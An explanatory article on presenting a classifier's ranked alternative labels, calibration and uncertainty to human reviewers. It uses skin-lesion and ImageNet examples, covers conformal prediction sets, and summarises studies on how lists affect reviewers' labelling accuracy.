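# Showing human reviewers a classifier's alternative answers and its uncertainty

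## What does a classifier's top answer leave out?

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a scan, to one of a fixed list of labels. In medicine, image labelling and forensic identification, a human reviewer often makes the final decision after looking at the input and the program's output. Many displays show the reviewer a single label, the top answer, perhaps with a percentage beside it. They leave out the scores the program computed for all the other labels. Researchers in machine learning, medicine and human-computer interaction have tested what reviewers do when they also see the alternatives (the labels ranked below the top answer), the classifier's uncertainty, or the reasons for each label.

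Skin lesions are a convenient example because the field shares a public image collection with seven labels. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, released 10,015 magnified photographs of pigmented lesions from clinics in Austria and Australia. Ordinary moles, or nevi, make up 6,705 of them. The rest are melanomas (1,113), benign keratoses (1,099), basal cell carcinomas (514), precancerous actinic keratoses (327), vascular lesions (142) and harmless dermatofibromas (115).

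### From an image to one label

A neural network for this task ends in seven numbers, one per label, called logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_7$ into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The label with the highest score becomes the top answer, and its score becomes the stated confidence. Sorting all seven gives the ranking.

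Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, call these scores pseudo-probabilities, since nothing in the softmax step makes them match real-world frequencies. The seven labels cover a little over 95% of the pigmented lesions that the two clinics see. For a lesion outside the list, the scores still add up to 1 and one of the seven labels still ranks first.

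Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct label is among the k highest-scoring ones. Top-1 accuracy is ordinary accuracy, and the gap between top-1 and top-3 accuracy is the share of cases in which the top answer is wrong but the correct label ranks second or third. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports both figures for three models. CLIP, an image model, sorted photographs of everyday objects into 20 labels with 83.3% top-1 and 95.0% top-3 accuracy. A RoBERTa language model that sorted Reddit comments into ten emotions scored 67.2% and 94.4%, and a larger RoBERTa that labelled names in Wikipedia sentences scored 91.1% and 98.3%. In the emotion task, the correct label ranked second or third in more than four-fifths of the errors. A list of three labels out of ten would contain the correct one 30% of the time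 by chance, but a display that shows only the top answer still leaves out many correct labels that the model ranked second or third.

### Two cases with the same top score

Take two lesions with invented scores:

| Label | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Melanoma | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Benign keratosis | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Actinic keratosis | 0.02 | 0.09 |
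| Dermatofibroma | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Vascular lesion | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Margin (highest score minus second) | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Entropy | 1.13 nats | 1.66 nats |

A display with only the top answer shows "nevus, 46%" both times. The margin makes A look like the uncertain case: two labels are almost level, and a small change in the image could swap them. Entropy gives the opposite verdict. It measures how widely the scores spread over the whole list,

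$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

and runs from 0, when one label has everything, to $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$ when all seven are equal. (With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the two cases come to 1.63 and 2.39 bits.) By this measure B is the uncertain one.

So "uncertain" means two different things, and if a hospital sends its most uncertain cases to a senior reviewer, the formula its software uses will affect which cases are sent. The two lesions also call for different displays. In case A, two labels account for 0.89 of the total score, while in case B it takes six of the seven labels to reach 0.89. A prediction set, a list whose length varies with the classifier's uncertainty, would be short for A but would include most of the labels for B, which makes it nearly useless there.

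### Does 0.46 mean 46%?

A classifier's confidence shows how likely its answer is to be right only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. To calculate it, an evaluator sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases.

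Much of what people repeat about neural networks and confidence comes from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017). The paper compared a five-layer network of 1998 design with a 110-layer network of 2016 design on small photographs. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. The paper also proposed a simple fix called temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a single number T, chosen on held-out cases, before the softmax step. This changes the spread of the scores but keeps their ranking.

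Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer image models and found the opposite fault on ImageNet, the standard collection of web photographs. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, was right 86.2% of the time, but its confidence tended to be too low, with an ECE of 0.094. Temperature scaling cut that to 0.016. But when the researchers severely corrupted the photographs, recalibration left one model, EVA, worse calibrated than before. When they fine-tuned networks on HAM10000 and corrupted the skin images, calibration error rose along with the error rate, as it had in older models.

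*Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that most models that answer questions about images in words stated too much confidence in their answers. The exception was OpenAI's o3, which has since been superseded. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions with a mean confidence of 0.999 and got 55.6% right. The way the evaluation turned word probabilities into a single confidence may explain part of this gap, but a reviewer who saw "99.9%" beside every answer would still learn nothing from it.

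Most of this work checks only the top score, which is not enough for showing alternatives. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, separates calibration of the highest score from calibration of each label's score and of the whole list at once. A classifier can pass the first check, which is the easiest, and fail the others. Suppose it gives 0.8 to all its top answers, is right in 90% of its nevus calls and 40% of its melanoma calls, and makes four nevus calls for every melanoma call. It is right 80% of the time on average, which matches its score, but its score for melanoma calls is twice what it should be. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) gives a formal example of this kind. *Beyond temperature scaling* (2019) shows the problem in practice, with an image network whose top score was nearly calibrated after temperature scaling while its label-by-label scores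 were still far off. Anyone who prints a percentage next to the second and third labels should check those percentages separately.

### When the second label decides the action

Count an unnecessary biopsy as a cost of 1 and a missed melanoma as a cost of 20, and ignore everything else. If the probability of melanoma is p, leaving the lesion alone costs 20p on average, and a biopsy costs 1 − p. The biopsy is cheaper when

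$$1 - p < 20p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \tfrac{1}{21} \approx 0.048.$$

The formula does not use melanoma's rank. In case A, leaving the lesion has an average loss of 8.6, against 0.57 for a biopsy. In case B, the losses are 1.8 and 0.91. Both lesions therefore need a biopsy, although the top answer for each is a harmless mole. A top answer of "nevus, 46%" does not show whether a biopsy is needed, because melanoma could account for much of the other 54% or none of it.

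Calibration can change the biopsy decision without changing the ranking of the labels. Suppose melanoma were one of the labels with 0.03 in case A. That is below the 1/21 threshold, so the lesion would not be biopsied. If held-out data then show that the classifier is overconfident and that T should be 2, the top score falls from 0.46 to 0.33 and each 0.03 rises to 0.08. A biopsy is now worthwhile, even though the top answer is the same.

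In *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023) compared treatment decisions based only on a classifier's top answer with decisions based on its scores for several diagnoses. They trained a convolutional network on HAM10000, tested it on 1,511 other images and applied two rules to the same scores. A naive rule chose the treatment that suits the top answer. A threshold rule compared the melanoma score with a set level, then did the same for the total of all malignant labels, and then for basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis separately. Each level was the median of the values that ten skin-cancer experts supplied. Of 307 lesions that needed treatment, the naive rule mismanaged 21.8% and the threshold rule 5.2%.

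These results were computed, and no dermatologist acted on the thresholds. Using the thresholds would also mean removing more benign lesions. In a second collection, from 524 high-risk patients with many moles, the naive rule would have removed 5 of 55 early melanomas, and two patients would have lost more than three benign lesions. The experts' median thresholds would have removed 14 of the melanomas, with 13 patients losing more than three benign lesions. The lowest threshold any expert gave would have removed 27, with 98 patients losing that many. Doctors and patients should decide how many needless excisions are acceptable to remove one more melanoma, and they cannot weigh this if they see only the classifier's top answer.

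Hullman and colleagues caution that a score calibrated for the image can still be wrong for the patient, because the doctor may know things the image does not show, such as that the lesion has changed since the spring. The threshold applies to the probability given everything the doctor knows, including the score. They also caution about how researchers grade decisions. A doctor who biopsies lesion A and learns from the laboratory that it is a harmless mole made a good decision, but many experiments on reviewers count only correct labels and may mark it as an error.

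### Ambiguous cases and untrained models

Margin and entropy describe the shape of the scores. They leave open where the uncertainty comes from, and there are two quite different sources.

Case ambiguity, or aleatoric uncertainty, comes from the case itself. If 43 of every 100 lesions that look like lesion A turn out to be melanomas, even a perfect classifier would give melanoma 0.43, and competent experts would disagree on the label. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, comes from the classifier's limited data or training. HAM10000 has only 115 dermatofibromas, so a network may spread its scores across several diagnoses when it is given an unusual dermatofibroma that any dermatologist would recognise. According to *JUCAL* (2026), model uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate, but case ambiguity will not. New measurements, such as a second photograph some months later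 or a biopsy, can reduce case ambiguity, however.

A single list of scores doesn't show whether uncertainty comes from case ambiguity or model uncertainty. A common remedy is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and compare their scores. Suppose ten networks average 50% nevus and 50% melanoma, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If every network gives 50–50, the entropy comes from within each network, which is a sign of case ambiguity. If five networks give nearly all the score to nevus and five to melanoma, each has almost no entropy and almost all of it comes from their disagreement, which is a sign of model uncertainty. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) describes ensembles in these terms.

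Researchers disagree about how cleanly case ambiguity can be separated from model uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent work that questions whether the two can be separated in large models. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that the boundary depends on what information is allowed. A coin toss, for example, is pure chance until somebody measures the coin's motion. The rough distinction is still useful to a reviewer, because case ambiguity is a reason to gather more evidence or ask a colleague, while model uncertainty is a reason to give the classifier's ranking less weight.

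Training data can give no sign that some cases are ambiguous. Tschandl and colleagues excluded lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, such as "favor nevus but cannot rule out evolving melanoma in situ". This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means the collection has one firm label per image and lacks many of the lesions experts would argue about.

### What counts as relying too much

An override is a final decision that differs from the top answer. Over-reliance is accepting the classifier's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. The number of overrides alone reveals little about either, as *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows with a small calculation. Suppose a classifier is right in two-thirds of cases and reviewers accept its answer in two-thirds of cases. Their accuracy is 100%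 if they override only wrong answers and choose the right label each time, but 33.3% if they override only right answers.

To see what the classifier's output changed, an experimenter needs the reviewer's answer from before the output appeared. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, and 20 of them collected a first answer in this way. (Twenty of the 22 also recruited lay people, which limits what they can tell a hospital.) That gives four combinations:

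| | Top answer right | Top answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer's first answer right** | They agree. Moving away is under-reliance. | Keeping the first answer is a correct override. Switching to the top answer is over-reliance. |
| **Reviewer's first answer wrong** | Switching to the top answer corrects the error. Keeping the first answer is under-reliance. | Accepting the top answer is over-reliance. Keeping a different wrong label is an override that is still wrong. An alternative may be right. |

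Most of the research concerns the two cases in which only one party, the reviewer or the classifier, is right at first. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a rate for each in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the definitions. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the reviewer switches to the right answer when the reviewer's first answer was wrong and the classifier was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the reviewer keeps the right answer when the first answer was right and the classifier was wrong. Neither rate applies when the reviewer's first answer matches the classifier's top answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer from such a match whether the reviewer relied on the classifier at all.

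The bottom right cell, where the reviewer and the classifier are both wrong, matters most for showing alternatives, and these measures handle it badly. If there are only two labels, both must have picked the same one, but with seven they can pick different wrong labels while the classifier ranks the right one second. Suppose lesion A is a melanoma and the reviewer's first answer is benign keratosis. If the reviewer sees only the classifier's top answer, nevus, the patient is sent home whichever of the two the reviewer picks. The full ranking also shows melanoma, at 0.43.

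If the reviewer then switches to melanoma, the result depends on the scoring scheme. Raees and Papangelis compare how schemes score a correct final decision when the reviewer's first answer and the classifier's top answer were both wrong. The traditional scheme counts it as appropriate reliance, another scheme labels it "beneficial under-reliance", and the two rates of Schemmer and colleagues exclude it. An experiment that counts only overrides would record the switch as a rejection of the classifier, although the reviewer took the classifier's second answer.

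## How is the list of alternatives chosen, and how long should it be?

The simplest rule for choosing the alternatives is a top-k list, which shows the k highest-scoring labels and keeps k the same for every case. Another rule shows every label whose probability is above a cut-off, such as 0.05. Conformal prediction also uses a cut-off but computes it from past cases, so that the list contains the correct label in a chosen share of cases, called its coverage.

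The two invented lesions from the previous section both have "nevus, 46%" as their top answer. The simpler rules treat them like this:

| Rule | Lesion A | Lesion B |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | Nevus, melanoma and one of two labels tied at 0.03 | Nevus and two of six labels tied at 0.09 |
| Every label at 0.05 or more | Nevus, melanoma | All seven |
| Every label at 0.10 or more | Nevus, melanoma | Nevus |

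On lesion A, the third place goes to a label with almost no support. On lesion B, the software fills two places from six equally probable labels, so the order in which it stores them may determine whether the reviewer sees melanoma. A probability cut-off adapts better to each case, but a small change in its value can matter a great deal. A cut-off of 0.10 leaves melanoma off the list for lesion B, although its probability of 0.09 is almost twice the level at which a biopsy became worthwhile.

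Neither a top-k list nor a hand-picked cut-off lets the designer fix the coverage in advance. Cresswell and colleagues note that the error rate of a top-k list is measured after choosing k. Coverage can also be adjusted only in steps, because k must be a whole number. With a hand-picked cut-off, an uncalibrated score of 0.05 may not mean a 5% chance that the label is correct.

### Computing the cut-off from past cases

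*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, presents the method as a way to put rigorous error bounds on predictions with no assumptions about the model and few about the data. The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the calibration cases separate from the training cases. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps:

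1. Hold out n labelled cases that played no part in training the classifier.
2. For each one, compute a calibration score, which is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. The score is near 0 when the classifier did well and near 1 when it was badly wrong.
3. Choose an error rate α. Sort the calibration scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold, $\hat{q}$.
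4. For a new case, list every label whose probability is at least $1 - \hat{q}$.

Suppose nine held-out cases have the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.22, 0.30, 0.41, 0.55, 0.68 and 0.90, where each score is one minus the probability the classifier gave the true label. With an error rate of 20%, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.68, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.32 to enter the list. With an error rate of 10%, the position is 9 and the threshold is 0.90, so a label needs a probability of only 0.10.

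| Probabilities of four labels | Labels listed at 20% error | Labels listed at 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.45, 0.40, 0.15, 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.30, 0.28, 0.22, 0.20 | None | 4 |

The rule in the last step is an ordinary probability cut-off, but the method gives a reason for choosing 0.32 over some other number. It also shows when a designer has too few calibration cases for the error rate they want. For a 5% error rate, the position would be 9.5, rounded up to 10, but there are only nine scores. Only a list of every label would then meet the target. A designer needs at least nine calibration cases for a 10% error rate and at least 19 for a 5% one.

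### The guarantee and its condition

If the calibration scores have no ties, the prediction set C for a new case with true label Y satisfies

$$1 - \alpha \;\le\; P(Y \in C) \;\le\; 1 - \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The lower bound holds even with ties. Angelopoulos and Bates credit it to Vovk, Gammerman and Saunders, and the nine scores illustrate why it is true. The new case's true label is unknown, but it has some score. If the new case and the nine old ones come from the same source in no special order, that score is equally likely to take any rank from first to tenth. The true label enters the set whenever its score is among the eight lowest of the ten, and so no larger than 0.68, which happens eight times in ten.

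This argument holds even if the classifier is poor. With a useless classifier, the method still reaches its target coverage, but only by listing a large and essentially random selection of labels. Coverage alone is therefore no evidence of quality, and should be reported with the average length of the list.

The argument depends on the new case being equally likely to take any rank. This holds when every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Independent draws from one population meet this condition, but the proof doesn't require independence. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, the guarantee no longer applies because a team calibrates the system on MRI scans from equal numbers of infants and adults, then uses it where 95% of patients are adults.

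Selecting cases by hand also breaks the coverage guarantee. Cresswell and colleagues make this objection to an earlier experiment in which the researchers picked test images because the top answer was wrong or the set was small. A clinic would have the same problem if it calibrated on all its lesions but showed lists only for those its doctors found difficult, because the printed coverage would apply to the full mix of easy and hard lesions.

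The designer can correct for a change in the mix of cases by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new ones. This works only if the designer knows how the mix has changed and the relation between image and label has stayed the same. Otherwise, the designer needs fresh labelled cases from the place where the system will run.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples a designer might have drawn. The threshold from any one sample has long-run coverage somewhat above or below the target. With nine calibration cases and a 20% target error rate, Angelopoulos and Bates's formula implies that about one sample in five will lead to coverage below 70%. They recommend about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92% for a 90% target.

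### What an empty list means

In the worked example, probabilities of 0.30, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 produced an empty set at the 20% error rate because none reached the cut-off of 0.32. One of the four labels may well be correct, and the case counts as one of the method's permitted misses. A reviewer should take the empty set to mean that the classifier has no strong candidate, and should examine the case without relying on the ranking. A message that no label reached the cut-off, with the full ranking one click away, would be safer than a blank space, which a hurried reader could take for "nothing found".

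The empty set does not show whether the probabilities are low because the case is ambiguous, the model is uncertain or the correct label is not among the classifier's options. A designer who wants a warning about unfamiliar cases needs a separate test. Angelopoulos and Bates describe one that scores how unusual the image itself is, with a threshold set to flag no more than a chosen share of ordinary cases.

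Some methods also return empty sets for a reason unrelated to the case, which is to keep coverage from exceeding the target. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) gives an example with true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and a target coverage of 50%. Always listing only the first label would give 60% coverage, so the randomised version of the method returns an empty set one time in six, which lowers coverage to 50% (five-sixths of 0.6 is 0.5). Similarly, a perfect classifier with a 90% target would return the correct label nine times in ten and an empty set the tenth time. This makes sense for comparing methods in a paper, but it would be hard to defend in a tool that doctors use.

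One fix is to show the top answer whenever the set is empty, which can only raise coverage. But the reviewer would then see a single label both for the case with a top probability of 0.30 and for the case with 0.90, and couldn't tell from the display that the classifier was less certain about the first.

### Lists that grow with difficulty

Applying one cut-off to every label in every case may give the hardest cases the shortest lists, because few labels can reach the cut-off when the probabilities are spread thin. Romano and colleagues proposed adaptive prediction sets (APS), which use a running total instead. The calibration score is the sum of the probabilities from the top answer down to and including the true label. In a case with probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, the score is 0.85 if the true label ranks second and 1.00 if it ranks third. The threshold comes from the sorted scores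 as before. For a new case, the software adds labels to the list, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.82, the three cases in the worked example get one, two and four labels. The case with the flattest probabilities gets the longest list. This version always includes at least the top answer.

Designers have to calibrate the total probability at which they stop adding labels to a list, because real classifiers' probabilities are imperfect. For instance, a designer who wants the lists to contain the correct label 90% of the time may have to continue until the total reaches 0.93, whereas 0.90 would be enough if the probabilities were perfect.

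APS works less well when there are hundreds of labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction*, found that its lists for ImageNet's 1,000 labels were much longer than necessary. Far down the ranking, the probabilities are tiny and their order is mostly chance. When the true label of a calibration case lies somewhere in that tail, its running total is close to 1, and enough such cases push up the threshold for everybody. Their remedy, regularised adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), adds a penalty for low rank. Leaving out a random term that breaks ties, the score of a label in rank r is

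$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{r} p_{(j)} + \lambda \max(0,\; r - k_{\text{reg}}),$$

where $p_{(j)}$ is the j-th highest probability. With $k_{\text{reg}} = 5$ and λ = 0.1, the first five labels carry no penalty, the sixth carries 0.1 and the seventh 0.2, so a label deep in the tail rarely gets in.

The researchers compared the rules on nine networks, all since outperformed by newer ones. These are the results for one of the nine, ResNet-152, with a target of 90%. ImageNet-V2 is a newer and harder collection of photographs with the same labels.

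| Rule | Coverage, ImageNet | Average labels, ImageNet | Average labels, ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop when probabilities total 0.90 | 89.5% | 9.8 | 25.8 |
| Top-k | 90.0% | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| APS | 90.0% | 10.4 | 27.2 |
| RAPS | 90.0% | 2.1 | 5.7 |

The top-k rule switched between two neighbouring list lengths to reach exactly 90% coverage. RAPS cut the APS lists to about a fifth of their length, but on ImageNet its lists were only half a label per image shorter than the top-k lists. The last column shows the effect of fresh calibration cases. The network's accuracy fell from 78% on ImageNet to 67% on ImageNet-V2, but coverage stayed at 90% because the researchers recalibrated on the new photographs. The reviewer would see longer lists because the classifier was less accurate.

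Cresswell and colleagues matched RAPS sets to a top-3 list by setting their error rate to the list's error rate on the calibration cases. The RAPS sets averaged 1.68 labels for everyday objects, 2.49 for emotions and 1.82 for names. Their coverage on the test cases was within one percentage point of the top-3 list's for objects and names. For emotions, the sets were about half a label shorter than the list but included the correct answer less often, in 91.8% of cases compared with 94.4%.

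Lists that are short on average can still include some very long ones. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) applied RAPS with a 95% target to a more accurate network, a Wide ResNet. More than half of 25,000 ImageNet photographs got at most one label, but 1,179 got between 101 and 1,000. A plain list of ten labels would have contained the correct one 97.9% of the time. When the researchers corrupted photographs with blur, snow or frost, which could void the coverage guarantee, coverage held up well but the sets for hard images became much larger.

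### What 90% on average can hide

The guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is the average over all cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Sets that always contain the correct label for group A and never for group B would have 90% coverage, but they would be useless to a reviewer who works mainly with group B.

The stronger property, 90% coverage for every possible input, is called conditional coverage. No method can guarantee it without further assumptions about the data. Designers can still check coverage within groups that matter to them, and one simple check is to group cases by the length of their list. Angelopoulos and colleagues did so for ResNet-152 with a 90% target and three strengths of the RAPS penalty:

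| Labels in the set | No penalty (APS) | Light penalty (λ = 0.001) | Heavy penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 88% | 88% | 93% |
| 2–3 | 91% | 91% | 94% |
| 4–6 | 91% | 91% | 83% |
| 7–10 | 93% | 93% | none |
| 11–100 | 94% | 93% | none |
| 101–1,000 | 97% | 90% | none |

The heavy penalty on long lists limited every list to five labels. About 30% of the images were in the group with four to six labels, where coverage was only 83%. Higher coverage on the easy images brought the overall figure up to 90%. A display that printed "90%" beside each list would therefore overstate coverage for the longer lists, which reviewers most need to question. The light penalty kept coverage close to 90% at every list length, but some lists had more than 100 labels.

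Coverage can also differ between labels. On the skin-image collection HAM10000, a 90% target allows about 1,001 lists to omit the correct label. The guarantee would hold even if all of these were among the 1,113 melanomas, which would leave melanoma off the list in nine out of ten melanoma cases. No reasonable classifier would perform this badly, but only measuring coverage for melanoma separately can show how much better a real classifier does.

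Class-conditional coverage is the share of cases with a given true label whose list contains that label. To guarantee it, a designer calibrates separately for each label. The melanoma threshold comes from the melanomas in the calibration set, the nevus threshold comes from the nevi, and so on. The true label of a new case is unknown, so the software compares each candidate label's score with the threshold for that label.

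Setting a separate threshold for each label is practical with seven skin diagnoses. If the designer held back a fifth of HAM10000 for calibration, it would include about 23 dermatofibromas, which is enough for a 90% or 95% target. If a label has fewer than nine calibration cases, there is no 90% threshold for it, so it has to go on every list.

### Rare labels

*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) tested a ResNet-50 network on two collections in which a few species have many photographs and most have only a handful. Pl@ntNet-300K covers 1,081 plant species, and iNaturalist-2018 covers 8,142 species. After the usual data split, 105 of the Pl@ntNet-300K species had no calibration photographs.

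With a single threshold and a 90% target, the plant lists averaged 1.57 names. They contained the right name 90.7% of the time overall, but half the time or less for 421 species. Using a separate threshold for each species fixed that problem but raised the average length to 780 names, because every species with too few calibration photographs went on every list.

The researchers propose two compromises. The first, prevalence-adjusted softmax, divides each label's probability by how common the label is and applies conformal prediction to the result. A species with a probability of 0.02 that makes up 0.05% of the collection scores 40, while a species with a probability of 0.60 that makes up 6% scores 10, so the rare species now enters the list first. If the probabilities are correct, this rule gives the highest possible coverage, averaged with equal weight on each species, for a given average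 list length.

The second compromise uses a weighted average of the common threshold and the label's own threshold. Moving slightly from the separate thresholds toward the common one makes the lists much shorter, because a threshold of exactly 1 includes a label even when its probability is zero. A threshold just below 1 excludes hundreds of such labels.

| Method, 90% target | Plants: average names | Plants: species covered half the time or less | iNaturalist: average names | iNaturalist: species covered half the time or less |
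|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 1.57 | 38.9% | 10.9 | 5.8% |
| Prevalence-adjusted | 2.57 | 16.7% | 11.3 | 4.2% |
| Average, weighted heavily towards separate thresholds | 7.58 | 9.8% | 55.8 | 1.0% |
| Separate thresholds | 780 | 0% | 7,430 | 0% |

For the plants, the prevalence adjustment more than halved the number of badly covered species while adding one name to the average list. It helped much less on iNaturalist. The threshold average guarantees only 80% coverage when the target is 90%, though its measured coverage was above 90% on both collections. Neither compromise can make up for having very few examples of a species. The plant collection has four photographs of *Abeliophyllum distichum*, an endangered shrub, and in the test neither the single threshold nor the prevalence adjustment put its name on the list.

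Dividing by prevalence can remove the top answer from the list when its label is very common. Nevi make up 67% of HAM10000 and melanomas 11%. For lesion A, the adjusted values are 0.69 for nevus, 3.9 for melanoma and 1.7 for dermatofibroma. A cut-off of 1 would list melanoma and dermatofibroma but leave out nevus, the top answer. A designer would probably want to put nevus back.

Ding and colleagues also let the user give some labels more weight. When they raised the weight of 33 at-risk plant species, coverage of those species improved, the lists became slightly longer, and other species showed no discernible loss. A hospital could give melanoma more weight in the same way. Rare labels also matter in image labelling because, if users mostly confirm names from the list and the system later trains on their answers, a species that never appears on the list will become even rarer in the training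 data.

### A skilled reviewer and a guesser

Whether a list of 780 labels is useful depends on who reads it. Ding and colleagues simulated two kinds of reviewer. The expert verifier picks the correct label whenever it is on the list, so its accuracy equals the coverage, whatever the list's length. The random guesser picks a label at random, so when the list contains the correct label, it finds it a quarter of the time on a list of four and almost never on a list of 780.

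Averaged equally over the plant species, coverage was 52.5% with one threshold, 75.5% with the prevalence adjustment and 97.6% with separate thresholds. The expert verifier's accuracies are the same, so this reviewer does best with the longest lists. The researchers also simulated reviewers who act as experts in some share of cases and guess in the rest. Separate thresholds did well only when that share was high, while the other two methods did well at every share. Compared with the single threshold, the prevalence adjustment improved results for the worst-served species and slightly worsened them for the best-served ones.

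No people took part in these simulations, and both reviewers are extremes. The guesser always does best with the top answer alone, since the average probability of the labels on a list cannot exceed the highest one. The expert verifier would do best with a list of every label in existence. A sensible length lies between the two and depends on how often the reviewer can recognise the correct label on sight. If that share is g, and a list of m labels contains the correct one with probability C, the reviewer is right with probability

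$$gC + (1 - g)\frac{C}{m}.$$

Applied to the two lesions, with their probabilities taken at face value, the formula gives these accuracies:

| List shown | Guesser (g = 0) | Half-skilled (g = 0.5) | Expert verifier (g = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion A, top answer only | 46% | 46% | 46% |
| Lesion A, two labels | 45% | 67% | 89% |
| Lesion A, all seven | 14% | 57% | 100% |
| Lesion B, top answer only | 46% | 46% | 46% |
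| Lesion B, two labels | 28% | 41% | 55% |
| Lesion B, all seven | 14% | 57% | 100% |

For lesion A, a second label helps any reviewer who can recognise the correct diagnosis in more than about 3% of cases. For lesion B, the threshold is 67%, so the half-skilled reviewer does better with either the top answer alone or all seven labels than with two. Always showing two labels would therefore help this reviewer with lesion A but make them less accurate on lesion B. The formula doesn't account for the extra time it takes to check seven labels instead of two, and Ding and colleagues say their own simulation leaves out this effort.

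## Do people label more accurately with a list than with one answer?

Lay people label slightly more accurately on average with a list than with one answer, but a list greatly improves accuracy on some images and greatly reduces it on others. The most direct comparison is an online experiment published by Zhang and colleagues in 2024. They recruited 600 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and asked each to label 16 photographs with one of ImageNet's 1,000 names. One group had no help. The other three saw a Wide ResNet's top answer, its ten highest-scoring labels, or a RAPS prediction set with a 95% coverage target. Participants were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with ten labels and 66% with a set, so a list added one to three percentage points to the more than 20 gained from seeing the top answer.

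These averages come from a deliberately difficult mix of images. Each participant labelled four ordinary photographs and 12 that the researchers had corrupted with heavy blur, snow or frost. Half of the images were "hard", meaning the classifier gave the correct label a probability below about 49%. In normal use, more than half of ordinary photographs would get a set of at most one label, so people with sets and people with the top answer would usually see much the same thing.

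### Where the lists helped and where they misled

On the ordinary photographs, participants did slightly worse with sets (73% right) than with the top answer (74%) or ten labels (76%). On the corrupted ones they did better with sets, at 63% compared with 59% for both other displays. Separate estimates for each group of images suggest that difficulty matters more than corruption:

| Photographs | Average labels in the set | Correct label shown: top answer / ten / set | Accuracy with top answer | Accuracy with ten labels | Accuracy with set |
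|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8.0 | 40% / 100% / 90% | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, easy | 16.6 | 100% / 100% / 100% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 30.1 | 0% / 60% / 90% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 90.8 | 10% / 20% / 90% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

On the easy corrupted images, the top answer was always right and the alternatives could only distract. Every set contained the right label, so the expert verifier that Ding and colleagues simulated would have scored 100%, but participants with sets chose a wrong label a fifth of the time. A list's coverage doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy for the person who reads it. *conformal prediction and people (2024)*, a blog post by a member of Zhang's team, points out that the team calibrated the sets in advance, without using any human decisions.

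On hard ordinary photographs, people's accuracy fell from 74% with sets averaging 8 labels to 53% with sets averaging about 51, even though 90% of the sets contained the correct label in both cases. Zhang and colleagues suspect that reading a long list is tiring. But the software gives longer sets to more difficult images, so some of that drop would have happened with any display.

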